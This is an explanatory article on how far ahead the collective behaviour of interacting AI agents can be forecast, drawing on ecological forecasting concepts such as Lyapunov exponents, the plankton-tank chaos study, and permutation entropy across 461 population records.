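# How far ahead the behaviour of interacting AI agents can be forecast

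## What a forecast horizon is and what limits it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions with little human direction. Agents form a population when each one's choices depend on what others have done, as with pricing programs that share a market or chatbots that post on a common network. Most of the interesting questions about a population concern its collective behaviour, such as whether prices will rise or which opinion will prevail. As with weather forecasts, answers to these questions get worse the further ahead they reach.

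El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran about 10,000 small populations. In a typical one, 32 language-model agents with different personas take sides on a two-sided question, send short messages to the agents they are connected to, and take sides again, for eight rounds. The researchers fitted a formula for the probability that an agent takes one side, given the sides its neighbours hold. When they gave the formula the true opinions in one round, it predicted the next round with 75 to 86 per cent accuracy, where random guessing would score 50 per cent. When they gave it only the opening opinions and fed its own predictions back in, its accuracy over the eight rounds was 61 to 77 per cent. How much of that drop comes from the formula and how much from the agents, and how accurate would the forecast be after eighty rounds?

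There is no general answer yet to how far ahead the behaviour of interacting AI agents can be forecast. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on the limits of prediction in fields from epidemics to stock prices. It lists as open questions whether populations made up entirely of generative AI agents will produce new kinds of unpredictability, and whether they will be more or less predictable than human societies. Ecologists have been forecasting populations for decades and have developed much of the vocabulary needed to answer these questions.

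### Horizon and threshold

Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, define the forecast horizon as the distance at which a forecast's proficiency falls below a threshold. Proficiency is any measure of how good the forecast is, such as the correlation between predicted and observed numbers. The threshold is the value below which the forecast is useless to the person who wants it. The distance is usually in time, but it can also be in space.

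The length of a forecast horizon depends heavily on the error threshold someone chooses. *The Ecological Forecast Horizon Revisited* (Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that forecasts tree height in the city forest of Freiburg. With a tolerance of one yield class, a grade that foresters use for the productivity of a stand, the average horizon was no more than 35 years for spruce and zero for Douglas fir. With a tolerance of two classes, and the same model and trees, the horizon for three of the five species extended to the end of the simulation.

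The horizon also depends on the variable being forecast. Petchey and colleagues simulated a community of competing species and forecast both the abundance of one species and the total biomass of all of them. The two horizons were similar when the species did not evolve, but when they did, total biomass stayed predictable for longer, perhaps because gains in some species offset losses in others. A population's forecast horizon is therefore defined only for a given variable and a required level of accuracy.

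A forecast horizon may be short because the system is hard to predict or because the forecaster's model or data are poor. Intrinsic predictability is the best predictability that any model of a system could reach. Realized predictability is what a particular model has reached with the data it had. Better data or a better model will help only if realized predictability is well below intrinsic predictability. Forecasters observe only the realized value, and Pennekamp (2019) points out that this value alone does not show whether the system is stochastic or the model is a poor choice. Ecologists therefore look for independent evidence, such as permutation entropy, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how varied the up-and-down patterns in a time series are.

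Weather forecasting shows how hard it is to establish an intrinsic limit. Meteorologists have long put the limit at about two weeks, a figure that goes back to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early atmospheric model doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, searched for the starting conditions from which GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, would best reproduce the weather of 2020. GraphCast's forecasts from those conditions kept some skill for 33 days, or 27.5 days by the stricter threshold that meteorologists commonly use. But the search relied on knowing the weather that followed, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time. The search also corrected some of GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the data. The same starting conditions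 reduced a second weather model's error by at most 21 per cent, compared with 86 per cent at ten days for GraphCast. The result casts doubt on the two-week limit but doesn't establish a new one.

### The growth of small errors

The best understood limit on forecasts comes from errors in the starting point. Take two copies of a system that differ at the start by a small amount δ₀. After t steps the difference is roughly

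δₜ = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearly identical states move apart. If λ is negative, the copies draw together and the initial error dies out. If λ is positive, the error grows exponentially. Chaos is the case in which a system follows fixed rules and stays within bounds, yet has a positive λ.

Now let Δ be the largest error the forecaster will accept. Setting the difference equal to Δ and solving for time gives the forecast horizon T:

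T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and T is in the unit of time used for λ. The formula goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Most importantly, T grows only logarithmically as measurement improves, so even much more precise measurements extend the forecast horizon only slightly.

The logistic map, a standard toy model of a population, is an example. If x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, its value at the next step is r·x·(1 − x), where r is the growth rate. At r = 4 the map is chaotic and λ is ln 2, or 0.693 per step, so an error doubles at each step on average. An initial error of 0.001 then reaches 0.1 after ln(100)/0.693, or about 6.6 steps. Measuring the starting population ten times more precisely adds only ln(10)/0.693, or about 3.3 steps, and measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds about 10 steps.

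One can check this by hand. If one copy starts at 0.300 and another at 0.301, they reach 0.321 and 0.258 after six steps, and 0.872 and 0.765 after seven, a gap of just over 0.1. If the second copy starts at 0.3001 instead, the gap passes 0.1 at the eleventh step, slightly later than the ten steps given by the formula. The growth is uneven because λ is an average. The first pair, for example, moves closer together between the second and third steps.

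A single system can contain both chaotic and stable parts. *Certified World Models* (2026) describes a test in which a learned model predicted an artificial system built from several components. One component was chaotic, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.693, and the model's predictions of it stayed within tolerance for only 3 to 10 steps, depending on how strict the tolerance was. Another had a negative exponent, and the model's predictions of it stayed within every tolerance for all 90 steps of the test.

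*Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026), a survey for engineers, treats the formula for the forecast horizon as an upper bound for any forecasting method. Petchey and colleagues more cautiously call it heuristic, and research on the atmosphere supports their caution. Smaller errors in the atmosphere grow faster, because the smallest disturbances occur in the fastest motions. Each tenfold gain in precision therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the formula overestimates the horizon.

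But it can be too strict for someone who wants only the broad picture. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on a simplified atmosphere with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. A network that saw only the slow variables, sampled at wide intervals, had an exponent about eight times smaller than the true system's. It also forecast those variables much better than a network trained on all the variables. Something similar may hold for agents, since the wording of single messages varies quickly while a group's average opinion may drift slowly, but confirming it would require measuring the error growth at both levels.

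### Chance events and changed rules

Everything so far assumes that the system follows fixed rules with no element of chance. Process noise is chance that affects the system itself, as opposed to errors in measuring it. In a small animal population, it includes chance differences in which animals breed and which die. Petchey and colleagues studied its effect with the Ricker model, another simple population model, set to behave chaotically. They used one version of the model as the true population and a slightly wrong version as the forecaster. Without noise, the horizon depended on how well the forecaster knew the starting population and the growth rate, and a precise starting count did not help if the growth rate was badly wrong. When they added random births and deaths to the true population, forecast accuracy dropped early and steeply, however good the forecaster's other information was.

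Language-model agents have this kind of noise built in, because a language model ordinarily picks its words by sampling from a probability distribution. El and colleagues ran each of their groups four times with the same personas, connections and question. The runs often ended in different kinds of outcome. For example, a group might keep its initial majority in one run and overturn it in another. Knowing more about the personas or the network would not remove these differences, so a forecaster can only give probabilities for the outcomes.

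A forecast may also fail because the rules change. For agents this can happen suddenly, when a company updates the underlying model or an operator rewrites a prompt. Even a prompt change that looks minor can matter. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) reports experiments in which agents had no instruction to synchronize, and the prompt's description of their shared situation determined whether they did. A forecaster who had studied such a population under one description would have learned little about its behaviour under the other.

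A change in conditions can make the current forecast wrong and also lengthen or shorten the horizon. Xu and colleagues describe a study of the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, a slow swing in ocean temperatures. In simulations of the past climate, forecasts of the oscillation remained skilful for about 7.3 years, but in simulations with the highest greenhouse gas emissions, this fell to 2.3 years. By the same reasoning, a horizon measured for one version of an agent population may not hold for the next version.

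### Trajectories and endpoints

Climate can be forecast decades ahead, even though weather is unpredictable beyond a few weeks, because the two forecasts have different targets. A trajectory forecast gives the path a system will take, step by step, as a weather forecast does for the coming days. An endpoint forecast gives only where the system will settle, or what its average will be. According to Xu and colleagues, the two kinds of forecast also differ in where their predictability comes from. Weather forecasts rely on the present state of the atmosphere, and chaos eventually makes that information useless. Climate forecasts rely increasingly on outside influences such as greenhouse gases, which keep acting long after the details of today's weather stop mattering.

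The logistic map at r = 4 behaves in the same way. Knowing the starting value to three decimal places is not enough to predict the value at step 50, but for almost every starting value the long-run average is exactly one half.

Similarly, El and colleagues could not reliably predict how a given group of 32 agents would end, because identical groups ended differently. But they could predict fairly well what share of groups would keep their first majority, switch, or end in another way. The predicted shares were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics questions and about 5 for political statements, and the largest error was around 10 points. That would be accurate enough for an operator who runs thousands of such groups and cares about the overall mix, but of little help to someone relying on a single group's verdict.

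Endpoints are not always easier to forecast. Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who let 14,341 people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs on a website. The researchers divided participants into separate "worlds" that began identically. Where people could see what others had downloaded, songs that were popular early by chance drew more downloads, and the final rankings differed greatly between worlds. An endpoint is predictable when different paths lead to the same place, but they may well lead to different places when agents imitate one another.

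### Potential, actual and relative horizons

Even when the target and threshold are settled, the horizon depends on what forecasters test the forecast against. Wesselkamp and colleagues distinguish three cases.

To find the potential horizon, the forecaster runs the same model many times from slightly different starting states and measures how long the runs take to spread too far apart to be useful. This assumes that the model is correct, so it gives an upper bound. In a simulation of two interacting species, the potential horizons were 25 and 27 generations, but they shrank to fewer than ten when a forecast began shortly before the season of sharp population swings. The system's Lyapunov exponents were negative, so the formula for T would have set no limit.

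The actual horizon comes from testing the model against observations, with all its faults included, and it gives a lower bound. The relative horizon is the point at which the model stops doing better than a simpler or established rival. (The published version, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, speaks of a forecast "limit" and calls the actual horizon "absolute".)

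A forecast's actual horizon can be longer or shorter than its relative horizon, as the same researchers found with soil temperature. They compared a machine-learning model, which started from measured temperatures, with an older physical model, which did not. In the deepest layer, the machine-learning model typically stayed within the tolerated error of 1.5 degrees for all 14 days of the test. But deep soil changes temperature slowly, and the older model stayed within that error for just as long. The machine-learning model was the more accurate of the two for four days in that layer and for nearly two days in the middle layer. At the surface, it typically exceeded the tolerated error after six hours but remained more accurate than the older model for twelve.

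A forecast needs a baseline for comparison. The usual ones are persistence, which predicts that nothing will change, and the long-term average. Wesselkamp's *Predictability or pondering prediction* treats this comparison as essential to judging skill, because it shows whether the model has improved on what one would have expected anyway. A baseline is especially important for agent populations. Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a rule that merely copies the present can look accurate while missing every change of opinion.

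A sophisticated model can also forecast less accurately than a crude one. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed the populations of El and colleagues with several models of his own, in 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. In all 16, models that used the neighbours' opinions predicted individual agents' next moves better than models that used only the group average. But they did not always forecast the group's average opinion over eight rounds better than simpler models. In one combination, which Itkin singled out because the reversal was so clear, the model with neighbours' opinions was off by 0.53 on a scale from −1 to +1, while a model that ignored all interaction was off by 0.17. On average over the eight rounds, the model with neighbours' opinions beat persistence, the assumption that no agent ever changes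 its opinion, in 11 of the 16 combinations. Persistence did at least as well in the other five.

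## A plankton community forecast from its own history

In March 1989 Reinhard Heerkloss of the University of Rostock began a laboratory experiment with a plastic cylinder of mud and water from an estuary on the southern Baltic coast, and he kept it going for more than eight years. In *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008) analysed his counts of the organisms inside and concluded that the community was chaotic and that its species could be forecast only 15 to 30 days ahead.

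### The tank and its forecasts

The cylinder was 74 centimetres high and held 90 litres of water. A food web came in with the water, and the researchers sorted it into ten groups: bacteria, three kinds of phytoplankton (microscopic drifters that live by photosynthesis), three kinds of grazers that ate the phytoplankton, predatory crustaceans that ate some of the grazers, and two kinds of crustaceans that lived on dead matter. Heerkloss kept the temperature at about 20 °C and the lamps on for 16 hours a day, and counted the organisms twice a week. The analysis leaves out the first two years because the lamps ran for only 12 hours a day during one winter. The remaining 2,319 days yielded 690 data points for each group. Most of the species had generations of a few days, so the record covers hundreds or thousands of generations.

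Conditions in the tank stayed constant, yet the abundances rose and fell by several orders of magnitude. The three kinds of phytoplankton peaked at different times, and several groups fluctuated with a period of about 30 days, as models of grazers and their food predict. Predators and their prey also tended to vary in opposite directions. These correlations were weak, and the researchers called their interpretation somewhat speculative, but the pattern suggests that interactions between the species caused the fluctuations.

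To measure predictability, Benincà and colleagues trained neural networks to forecast each group's abundance from its current abundance and that of the groups directly linked to it in the food web. They scored the forecasts by R², the share of the variation in observed abundance that a forecast accounts for. For most groups, R² was between 0.70 and 0.90 for forecasts of a few days, but much lower at 15 to 30 days. They took 15 to 30 days as the forecast horizon, without fixing an exact threshold.

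### The evidence for chaos

Random shocks can make forecasts of even a simple linear system less accurate the further ahead they go, so a decline in accuracy does not prove chaos. The researchers therefore compared their networks with the best linear model they could fit. Beyond a few time steps ahead, the networks' forecasts were significantly better for every group, so the community followed nonlinear rules to some extent.

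They then estimated the Lyapunov exponent in two ways. The direct method searches the record for pairs of moments when the community was in nearly the same state, and measures how quickly the two paths diverged afterwards. This gave exponents between 0.051 and 0.066 per day for seven groups and two nutrients, with a mean of 0.057. Because the values were so similar, the researchers saw all nine as parts of one chaotic system. The gap between paths stopped growing after about 20 to 30 days, in line with the forecasts.

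But noise also drives similar states apart, and the direct method can't separate its effect from that of chaos. The indirect method avoids this problem by calculating the divergence within a fitted model that contains no noise. It gave an exponent of 0.04 per day for the whole food web, with a lower confidence bound of 0.03. Its weakness is that the model may be wrong. The case for chaos is stronger because two methods with different weaknesses gave similar answers.

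An exponent of 0.057 means that errors grow fairly slowly. A small error takes about 12 days to double, and it grows by a factor of 2.4 in 15 days and 5.5 in 30. The forecasts failed within a month because their errors were already considerable after a few days. An R² of 0.8, for example, means a typical error of about 45 per cent of a group's normal variation. Reducing the initial error tenfold would add about 40 days, according to the formula for the forecast horizon. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the model has faults and every tank has some noise. The 15 to 30 days is a realized horizon, and the intrinsic one may be longer. The researchers' statement that long-term prediction "can be fundamentally impossible" is therefore better supported for forecasts a year ahead than for forecasts 31 days ahead.

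According to Science 2.0's *Chaos in food webs*, Benincà said that forecasters looking at the long term could "at best indicate within which boundaries species will fluctuate". Those boundaries are a kind of endpoint forecast.

### Reconstructing a state from one variable

The neural networks relied on knowledge of which groups ate which, which empirical dynamic modelling does not need. It forecasts a system by finding past periods in its record that resemble the present and looking at what followed them. Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, had already used this approach on physical systems such as moving fluids. George Sugihara and other ecologists developed it for populations.

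The first problem is to decide what counts as resembling the present, when the forecaster has counts of only one species. Imagine a population that eats down its food supply, so that crowding reduces growth one generation late. Let x be the population as a fraction of its maximum, and suppose that

next x = 2.2 × (current x) × (1 − previous x)

If x is now 0.50, the next value is 0.77 if x was 0.30 a generation ago, but 0.33 if it was 0.70. Someone who knows only the current value cannot tell whether the population is about to grow or shrink. Knowing the previous value as well lets them tell, because it provides the missing information about the food.

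The mathematician Floris Takens showed in 1981 that this works quite generally. In a system with fixed rules, the history of the variable the forecaster can see also contains information about the other variables. A list of enough lagged values of that variable (its value now, one step ago, two steps ago and so on) will therefore almost always identify the state of the whole system. The number of values in the list is called the embedding dimension, E. E is 2 in the example, and Benincà and colleagues used 6 for the direct method.

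### Simplex projection and the S-map

Simplex projection is the simplest way to forecast from such lists. Suppose the population in the example is now at 0.50 and was at 0.30 a generation ago. The forecaster does not know the rule but has a long record of past values. The forecaster first searches this record for the moments most similar to the present. The number of moments used is usually one more than the embedding dimension, so three here.

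| Past moment | Value then | Value one step before | Distance from the present | Weight | Value one step after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The distance is the straight-line distance between two points on a graph whose axes are the current and previous values. The weights fall exponentially with distance, as the tutorial *Simplex projection made simple* explains. Here the forecaster divides each distance by the smallest, which gives 1, 2 and 3, then calculates e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻³. Dividing these by their sum gives weights that add up to 1.

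The forecast is the weighted average of the values that came next, 0.67 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.73 + 0.09 × 0.68, or about 0.77. The true value is also 0.77, though a match this close is partly luck. To forecast five steps ahead, the forecaster averages the values five steps after each of the three moments. In a chaotic system the three paths will have spread apart by then, so their average will be a less accurate forecast.

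The S-map uses the whole record instead of a few neighbours. It fits a linear equation that predicts the next value from the lagged ones, and gives each past moment the weight

w = e^(−θd/D)

where d is that moment's distance from the present and D is the average distance. The parameter θ controls how local the fit is. At θ = 0 every moment has a weight of 1, and the S-map is an ordinary linear model. At θ = 2 a moment at half the average distance has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice the average distance has a weight of only 0.02.

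If the best forecasts come from a θ above zero, the system is nonlinear, meaning its response to a change depends on its current state. In the example, a small increase in the current population raises the next value by 1.54 times that increase if the previous value was 0.30, but by only 0.66 times if it was 0.70. A single linear equation has to use one figure for both cases, while the S-map can fit each separately. These local figures also show how much a small error would grow at each step. Ecologists can combine them along the record to estimate the Lyapunov exponent, a technique called the Jacobian method.

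### Telling chaos from noise

In 1990 Sugihara and Robert May, who had introduced chaos to ecology in the 1970s, used this kind of forecasting to test whether a jagged record came from a chaotic population or from a regular one counted badly. They treated one part of the record as a library of past moments and forecast the other part one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. They then plotted forecast skill, measured as the correlation between predicted and real values, against the number of steps ahead.

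If the population follows a regular cycle and the jaggedness comes from counting errors, the curve is flat. A forecast for next year is about as accurate as one for next week, because a counting error changes one count, not the population itself. If the population is chaotic, the curve starts high and falls, because small errors grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Sugihara and May applied the test to records of measles, chickenpox and marine phytoplankton.

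A well-known weakness of the test is that skill can also fall as forecasts reach further ahead when the noise is autocorrelated, meaning that each random value resembles the one before. Tsonis and Elsner (1992) pointed this out in *Nonlinear prediction as a way of distinguishing chaos from random fractal sequences*. A population that drifts up and down with runs of good and bad years is easy to forecast for tomorrow and hard to forecast for next year, even without chaos. They proposed telling the two cases apart by how the prediction error scales with time. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, likewise warned that some random processes can look like simple chaos. The plankton study's comparison with a linear model also addresses this objection, since a linear model should forecast a simple random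 drift about as well as a nonlinear one.

Better measurements do little to extend a forecast limited by chance events. They can extend one limited by chaos, though only slowly.

### How common chaos is in nature

One tank is weak evidence about populations in general, and for a long time ecologists thought that chaos was rare outside the laboratory. A 1995 survey found it in only about 10 per cent of 27 population records. Interest then faded, and nobody repeated the survey for over 25 years, according to Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought* (2022).

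Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch looked for chaos in 2022 in 172 records from a global database, each with between 30 and 197 observations. They first tested six detection methods on simulated populations that they already knew to be chaotic or not. Rogers reports in *Chaos in ecology is more common than you think* that three of the methods proved unreliable. One of these was the direct method that Benincà and colleagues had used, which wrongly found chaos in about two thirds of the simulated populations that had none. The tank's record was longer and cleaner than most of those they studied, but this error rate means that the case for chaos in the tank rests mainly on the indirect method and the comparison with a linear model.

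The Jacobian method, which was the most accurate, classified 58 of the 172 records (34 per cent) as chaotic. When the researchers restricted it to one dimension, so that it predicted each count from the previous count alone, the share fell to just under 10 per cent. This restriction probably explains much of the earlier failure to find chaos. In the example above, someone who looked only at the current value would see 0.50 lead to 0.77 one time and to 0.33 another, and would attribute the difference to chance.

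Short and noisy records leave room for doubt, and the researchers checked several ways in which they could have been misled.

- **Short records.** When they cut every record to 30 observations, 24 of the 58 chaotic ones no longer counted as chaotic. Among records with at least 70 observations, 58 per cent were chaotic. Short records therefore seem to hide chaos more often than they create it. In the simulations the Jacobian method missed 29 per cent of chaotic populations and wrongly flagged only 4 per cent of the others. If those rates held in nature, the true share would be about 45 per cent.
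- **Noise.** If the method were mistaking noise for chaos, the chaotic records should have been the harder ones to predict. They were slightly easier.
- **Trends.** Six of the records classified as chaotic had a strong trend or were close to linear. Without them the share is 30 per cent.
- **Shared locations.** Of the 34 plankton records, 33 came from one place, so they may reflect a single chaotic system counted many times. When the researchers counted places instead of records, 12 of 57, or 21 per cent, were chaotic. They also analysed 34 plankton records from three lakes and found chaos in 47 per cent.

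The last of these doubts is the hardest to dismiss, and 21 per cent may be the better estimate of how many ecosystems are chaotic, though it is still about twice the old one. Another objection, which the ecologist Aaron King raises in Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Chaos Found to Lurk in Ecosystems* (2022), is that the classical idea of chaos assumes stable background conditions, which climate change is removing.

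Laboratory work gives some independent support. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reanalysed a classic set of experiments with one predator and one prey species. Many replicates that began with similar numbers quickly diverged, and most showed signs of chaos. *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* shows that even a single species can behave this way, using single-celled organisms kept alone in constant conditions. Their numbers fluctuated irregularly in nearly all the experiments. Two experiments had positive Lyapunov exponents, a third had an exponent near zero, and the researchers could not reliably determine the exponent for a fourth.

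### Horizons and the pace of life

Chaos was much more common in some kinds of organism than in others. Rogers and colleagues found it in 81 per cent of phytoplankton records and 77 per cent of those for zooplankton, the small animals that drift with them. The figure was 43 per cent for insects, 29 per cent for bony fish, 18 per cent for birds and 16 per cent for mammals. Among the chaotic populations, the Lyapunov exponent fell as the −1/6 power of body mass:

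λ ∝ M^(−1/6)

The forecast horizon is inversely proportional to λ, so it should grow as the 1/6 power of mass. A one-kilogram bird weighs a million times as much as a one-milligram insect. If both populations are chaotic, the bird's λ should be about a tenth of the insect's, and its horizon about ten times as long for the same initial error and tolerance.

Small organisms also reproduce faster, and Benincà and colleagues had already suggested that horizons depend on generation time. Their horizon of 15 to 30 days equalled 5 to 15 plankton generations, depending on the species. Experiments with bacteria and other microbes that reproduce faster had given larger exponents, of 0.08 to 0.20 per day. The researchers found it "tempting" to extend the range of 5 to 15 generations to many other food webs. The horizon would then be three to nine days for diatoms, a kind of phytoplankton with generations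 of about 15 hours, and roughly 25 to 75 years for wolves, whose generations last almost five years.

The wolf figure is speculative because nobody has a long enough record to test it. Munch told Quanta Magazine that wolves may appear stable only because the data do not go back far enough. The scaling with body mass is also harder to establish than the count of chaotic populations. For the count, the researchers needed to know only whether each exponent was positive or negative. "We just wanted to get the sign right most of the time", Munch told Physics Today. The scaling depends on the exponents' actual values, and *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos* puts the number of observations needed for a precise value at 10,000 or more, which no record in the survey came close to. However, exponents from laboratory experiments and from the three lakes fit the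 same line as the field data, which would be surprising if the pattern came from estimation errors.

If forecast horizons do follow the pace of life, they are better compared in generations than in days. For AI agents, the equivalent of a generation is probably a round of interaction, in which each agent sees what others have done and responds. Agents may not follow the same scaling as animals, but a group that goes through a thousand rounds a day would pass a horizon of 100 rounds in less than two and a half hours.

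### Which species are easiest to forecast

Horizons also differ between species in the same community. In *Forecasting in the face of ecological complexity*, Daugaard, Munch and colleagues (2022) followed communities of microbes for five months to find out why. They kept each community in a two-litre bottle, with three levels of the food chain, and held some bottles at a constant temperature while varying it in others.

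The more interactions a species had, the better the forecasts of its abundance, even though more things could affect it. Species with more interactions also had weaker ones, so it is hard to say whether the number or the weakness helped. Forecasts also improved as the researchers gave their models more predictors, which fits the finding that one-dimensional models miss much of what is going on. Fluctuating temperatures made forecasts worse for three of the eight species.

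*Mixed Evidence for Species Diversity Affecting Ecological Forecasts* reports a later experiment on whether communities with more species are harder to forecast. The experiment compared communities in constant and declining light and did not settle the question.

How far ahead a plankton community can be forecast may depend on whether the forecaster wants to follow each species or only broad groups. *Intraseasonal predictability of natural phytoplankton population dynamics* compared the two in a simple model. When species neither interacted nor varied at random, forecasts of single species were perfect and grouping them made no difference. With interactions, random variation or both, groups were more predictable than single species, and larger groups more so than smaller ones. Moran, Graham and Tikhonov (2026), in *Emergent predictability in microbial ecosystems*, found a related pattern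 in two sets of real data. Descriptions that grouped microbial strains into broad classes were more predictive in communities with more species.

Forecasters can also predict some features of a chaotic system further ahead than others. Petchey and colleagues give the example of influenza. Its spread is chaotic, but forecasters have predicted the timing of an outbreak's peak up to seven weeks in advance.

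## 461 ecological time series: is the system or the model at fault?

It remains unclear whether a better model could have forecast the plankton tank further ahead. In *The intrinsic predictability of ecological time series*, Pennekamp, Iles and colleagues (2019) looked for a way to answer such questions without first finding the better model. For 461 records of wild and laboratory populations, they used the patterns in each record to estimate how predictable the population was, then compared this estimate with how accurate forecasts of it were. If the forecasts are much worse than the record's regularity would suggest, the model or the data are probably at fault.

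### New, redundant, lost and active information

The method comes from information theory, where the information in an observation is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine its value. Information is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss carries one.

Some of the information in a population count was already in earlier counts. If a lake held about 1,000 fish last month, a count of 950 this month is unsurprising. Pennekamp and colleagues call this repeated information redundant and the rest new. New information comes from events that the past does not determine, such as a storm or a run of chance deaths. In a chaotic population, it also comes from differences that were once too small to measure but have since grown.

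Forecasts depend on redundant information, but counting errors, long gaps between counts and clumsy data processing destroy some of it. The researchers call the destroyed part lost and the surviving part active:

total information = new + redundant

redundant information = lost + active

A forecaster can do little about new information. Better measurement can recover lost information, and a better model can use active information that a cruder one ignores. The researchers forecast a laboratory population of ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, in three ways. Always predicting the average worked worst. A linear model and empirical dynamic modelling, a more flexible method that can capture nonlinear structure, did about equally well, so the record probably held little such structure.

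### Permutation entropy

Christoph Bandt and Bernd Pompe introduced permutation entropy in 2002. It depends only on the order of the values in a record, not their size. Pennekamp and colleagues explain it with the series 6, 9, 11, 6, 8, 13, 5, 3. The first step is to take every run of three successive values and list the positions of the values from lowest to highest, which gives a "word" for each run.

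| Three values | Word |
|---|---|
| 6, 9, 11 | 1-2-3 |
| 9, 11, 6 | 3-1-2 |
| 11, 6, 8 | 2-3-1 |
| 6, 8, 13 | 1-2-3 |
| 8, 13, 5 | 3-1-2 |
| 13, 5, 3 | 3-2-1 |

Two of the words occur twice, so each has a frequency p of 1/3. Two occur once, with a frequency of 1/6. The permutation entropy H is the sum

H = −Σ p log₂ p

taken over all the words, which here comes to 1.92 bits. Three values can occur in six different orders, so the largest possible entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Dividing 1.92 by 2.58 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives 0.74. A series that always rises contains only the word 1-2-3 and scores 0. A long series of independent random numbers, known as white noise, contains all six words equally often and scores 1.

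Small counting errors can distort this measure. Suppose a population switches between a high level and a low one, and each count is slightly wrong. While the population stays at one level, the errors alone determine the order of the values, so the entropy is close to 1 even though the record has an obvious structure. Weighted permutation entropy reduces this problem by weighting each word by the variance of its three values. In the example, the drop from 13 to 5 to 3 has by far the largest variance, so its share of the total rises from 17 to 37 per cent, and the weighted entropy is 0.72. Pennekamp and colleagues used the weighted form throughout.

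The study of 461 ecological time series uses one minus the entropy as an approximation of intrinsic predictability. Xu and colleagues warn that this is an empirical index and not a strict upper limit on accuracy, so it is useful only for comparing one record with another. In the logistic map at r = 4, for example, the population falls only when it is above three quarters of its maximum, and it always lands below that level, so it rises next and never falls twice in a row. The other five possible orderings of three consecutive values are all common enough to give an unweighted entropy of 0.83. The index would put predictability at 0.17, even though anyone who knows the rule and the exact current value can predict the next value perfectly.

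### A first test on computer programs

The use of permutation entropy to diagnose poor forecasts came to ecology from computing. Garland, James and Bradley (2014), in *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, recorded how many instructions a processor completed per clock cycle while it ran three programs. This rate can be chaotic even for a four-line program, and it varies from highly regular to almost random depending on the program. The researchers ran each program 15 times and split one program's records into six phases, which gave 120 series.

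They forecast each series one step ahead with four methods: persistence, the average of all past values, a linear model, and a nearest-neighbour method closely related to simplex projection. They divided each error by the typical error of persistence on the earlier part of the record, so a score below 1 means a smaller error than that. Three of their eight types of record show the pattern.

| Record | Weighted entropy | Persistence | Average | Linear model | Nearest neighbour |
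|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-line program | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Matrix program, fifth phase | 0.68 | 1.00 | 20.87 | 2.37 | 0.72 |
| Compiler | 0.94 | 1.14 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.53 |

The four-line program's record had an entropy of 0.51, which suggested that it had more structure than the first three methods captured. The nearest-neighbour method captured that structure, but with only the first three methods the program might have seemed fairly unpredictable. The compiler's record had an entropy of 0.94, and no other method predicted it better than persistence.

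One phase of the matrix program did not fit the pattern. Its entropy was 0.96, but the linear model scored a respectable 0.71. Garland and colleagues attributed this to their error measure. The record had many brief dips, which persistence predicts badly, so other methods looked good by comparison. The error to expect at a given entropy therefore depends on the error measure, and a forecaster cannot assume that a figure from one study applies to another.

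### The 461 populations

Pennekamp and colleagues first simulated the logistic map at 500 growth rates between 3.4 and 3.9. Entropy and forecast error generally rose together as the map became chaotic. Both dropped near a growth rate of 3.84, where chaos gives way to a cycle that repeats every three steps.

For real populations, the study used data from laboratory experiments and the Global Population Dynamics Database, which the 2022 survey of chaos also used. It excluded records with fewer than 30 observations, gaps longer than one time step, or more than 15 per cent of values equal. It fitted an empirical dynamic model to the first two thirds of each record, used it to forecast the last third, and measured error as the root mean squared error divided by the range of observed values.

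The median record had 50 observations and a weighted entropy of 0.84. The median error was 0.19, so a typical forecast missed by about a fifth of the population's whole range.

Records with higher entropy were harder to forecast, as the researchers expected. Entropy explained 21 per cent of the variation in forecast error, and record length explained 18 per cent, with smaller errors for longer records. The degree of nonlinearity explained 6 per cent and the embedding dimension 4 per cent. All the factors together explained 35 per cent, which is less than the sum of the separate figures because each of those allows for the other factors. This is good evidence that entropy and forecast error are related, but nearly two thirds of the variation remains unexplained, and a moderately large error on a single record may mean nothing.

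### Records above the line

On a graph of forecast error against entropy, the records form a rising band. A line through the band gives the error to expect at each level of entropy. A record well above the line has a larger error than its entropy would explain, which suggests a poor model or poor data. A better model moves the record straight down, because the entropy does not depend on the model. Better measurement lowers both the error and the entropy, because it recovers lost information.

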